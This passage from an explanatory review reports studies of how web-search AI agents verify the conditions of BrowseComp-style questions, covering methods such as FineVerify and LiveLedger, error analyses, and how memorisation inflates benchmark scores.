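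Ko and colleagues forced one search agent, gpt-oss-120b, to continue when it would have stopped, which raised the average number of turns from 44 to 71. The share of underverified answers fell from 76% to 53%, but accuracy rose only from 39.1% to 41.3%. The extra searching left fewer conditions unchecked, but it mostly confirmed answers that were already right and did little to help the agent find a better candidate.

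Search agents can also fail after they find the right information. In a quarter of the failed runs in Liang and colleagues' study, the retrieved text contained the correct answer word for word. Similarly, the presentation of *Demystifying Deep Search* reports that leading models often scored 72% to 80% for their searches but far lower for the answers they produced from the evidence.

### Checking each condition before answering

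If agents lose track of conditions, a separate check before the answer might help. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FINEVERIFY*, do this in four steps:

1. A model splits the question into sub-questions, one for each condition.
2. An agent answers the question up to four times, which produces a set of candidates.
3. The model searches for evidence on each candidate and marks every condition as supported, not found or contradicted.
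4. The system returns the candidate with the largest share of supported conditions, and stops early if one candidate has support for all of them.

Across four tests, this raised the accuracy of GPT-5-mini from 59.2% to 67.4% and that of Gemini 3 Flash from 71.3% to 76.9%. Most of the gain comes from having four candidates to choose from. Other ways of using the same four attempts also helped:

| Method | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
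|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 59.2% | 71.3% |
| Most common answer | 60.1% | 73.1% |
| One overall verification score per candidate | 64.7% | 75.2% |
| A new answer written from all four | 66.3% | 76.8% |
| FineVerify | 67.4% | 76.9% |

FineVerify, which checks conditions one by one, beat a single verification score by 2.7 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.7 points for Gemini 3 Flash. It beat the best alternative by 1.1 points (about six questions) for GPT-5-mini and 0.1 points (about one question) for Gemini 3 Flash. Its advantage grew with more attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed collection of documents, FineVerify raised GPT-5-mini's score from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with sixteen, while the other methods levelled off or improved slowly.

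When Zhao, Chen and colleagues counted missing evidence ("not found") as "supported", GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus dropped from 60.5% to 50.5%, close to its score for a single attempt. In a small sample of wrong answers, only about 4% to 5% of the checks found a contradiction, so an agent that rejects candidates only when it finds a contradiction will accept many wrong ones.

In the same sample, wrong candidates from GPT-5-mini had support for 43% of the conditions, and those from Gemini 3 Flash for 81%. Human reviewers agreed with about 96% of the checks, but errors matter most where a condition lacks support. Among the wrong candidates from Gemini 3 Flash, the reviewers' corrections imply 20 such conditions, and the model had marked four of them as supported. The sample covers only five wrong answers per model, but this weakness matches Wen and colleagues' finding that LLM judges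 are worse at recognising broken conditions than satisfied ones.

Ko and colleagues built LiveLedger, which shows a search agent after every step which conditions have support for each candidate answer. With gpt-oss-120b, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 50.7%, and the share of underverified answers fell from 76% to 50%. The drop in underverified answers is less certain, because one model both kept the ledger and later judged whether the agent's answers had support. The share of answers that this model rated fully supported but the answer key marked as wrong rose from 7% to 18%. The accuracy gain doesn't have this problem, since GPT-5 graded the answers. With Tongyi DeepResearch, accuracy rose by only 2.2 points.

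Liang and colleagues repaired failed runs. Their auditor identified the decisive error, and the agent resumed from that point with instructions on what to change. This corrected 17.4% of Kimi K2.6's failures on a test of recent facts, compared with 9.4% when the agent started again. But the auditor received only runs already known to have failed. In ordinary use, someone would first have to identify the wrong answers.

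Other systems check conditions as part of deciding when to stop searching. In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (2026), each search targets a condition that still lacks support, and a fixed rule determines when the evidence is complete. The evaluation includes copies of questions with their evidence deleted. *Sage-A1.5* (2026) describes a model trained to review its own evidence, without a separate checker, when a search stalls or reaches an important conclusion.

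### What a high BrowseComp score leaves out

Final-answer scores have risen quickly. Deng and colleagues list Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 91.2% on BrowseComp and four other large models between 75% and 85%. Neither Ko and colleagues nor Sang and colleagues tested Kimi K3. In Ko and colleagues' study, more accurate agents generally left fewer conditions unchecked, so Kimi K3 probably leaves a smaller share unchecked than Tongyi DeepResearch does, but its BrowseComp score doesn't measure that share.

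A high score on BrowseComp shows that an agent handles enough of the conditions to single out the right answer, which is hard because wrong candidates often meet many of them. But BrowseComp's clues all describe one existing person or thing, so a candidate that fits several unusual clues will usually fit the rest, even if the agent never checks them. The conditions in an everyday request often lack this redundancy. A hotel that is cheap and near the station may well be noisy, so an agent asked for a quiet one will often get it wrong if it doesn't check the noise.

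Some of the score may also come from memory. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LiveBrowseComp*, gave six models four attempts at each BrowseComp question without search tools. Depending on the model, at least one attempt was correct on 20.4% to 44.5% of the questions. In a separate analysis of four models with search, more than half of the searches started from information that first appeared in the model's reasoning. Guessing first does no harm if the agent then checks the guess, but when these models retrieved a document that supported the answer, they used that document within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

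Fan and colleagues also removed every document that supported the answer and let the models search the rest. Average success fell to 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without searching. They interpret this as a failure, since a robust agent would keep a plausible answer when the search finds nothing. It is less clear that the drop shows a failure to check conditions, because the success rate doesn't distinguish agents that carefully give up an answer they can't support from agents that switch to a wrong one.

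To limit the role of memory, Fan and colleagues wrote 335 questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. Without search, every model scored below 2%. With search, scores were about 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although people needed similar effort for both tests. This suggests that memory contributes a lot to BrowseComp scores, at least for the models in that study, which are older than Kimi K3.

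An agent can even lose points by checking conditions strictly. When Zhao, Chen and colleagues used FineVerify to audit 200 BrowseComp-Plus questions, they found ten with errors. One asks about an article on an animated film and says the article's author "once received the AIA Henry Adams Medal". The official answer is *The Little Mermaid*, but the author and the medal winner are two people with the same name. An agent that checked this condition properly would have rejected the official answer.
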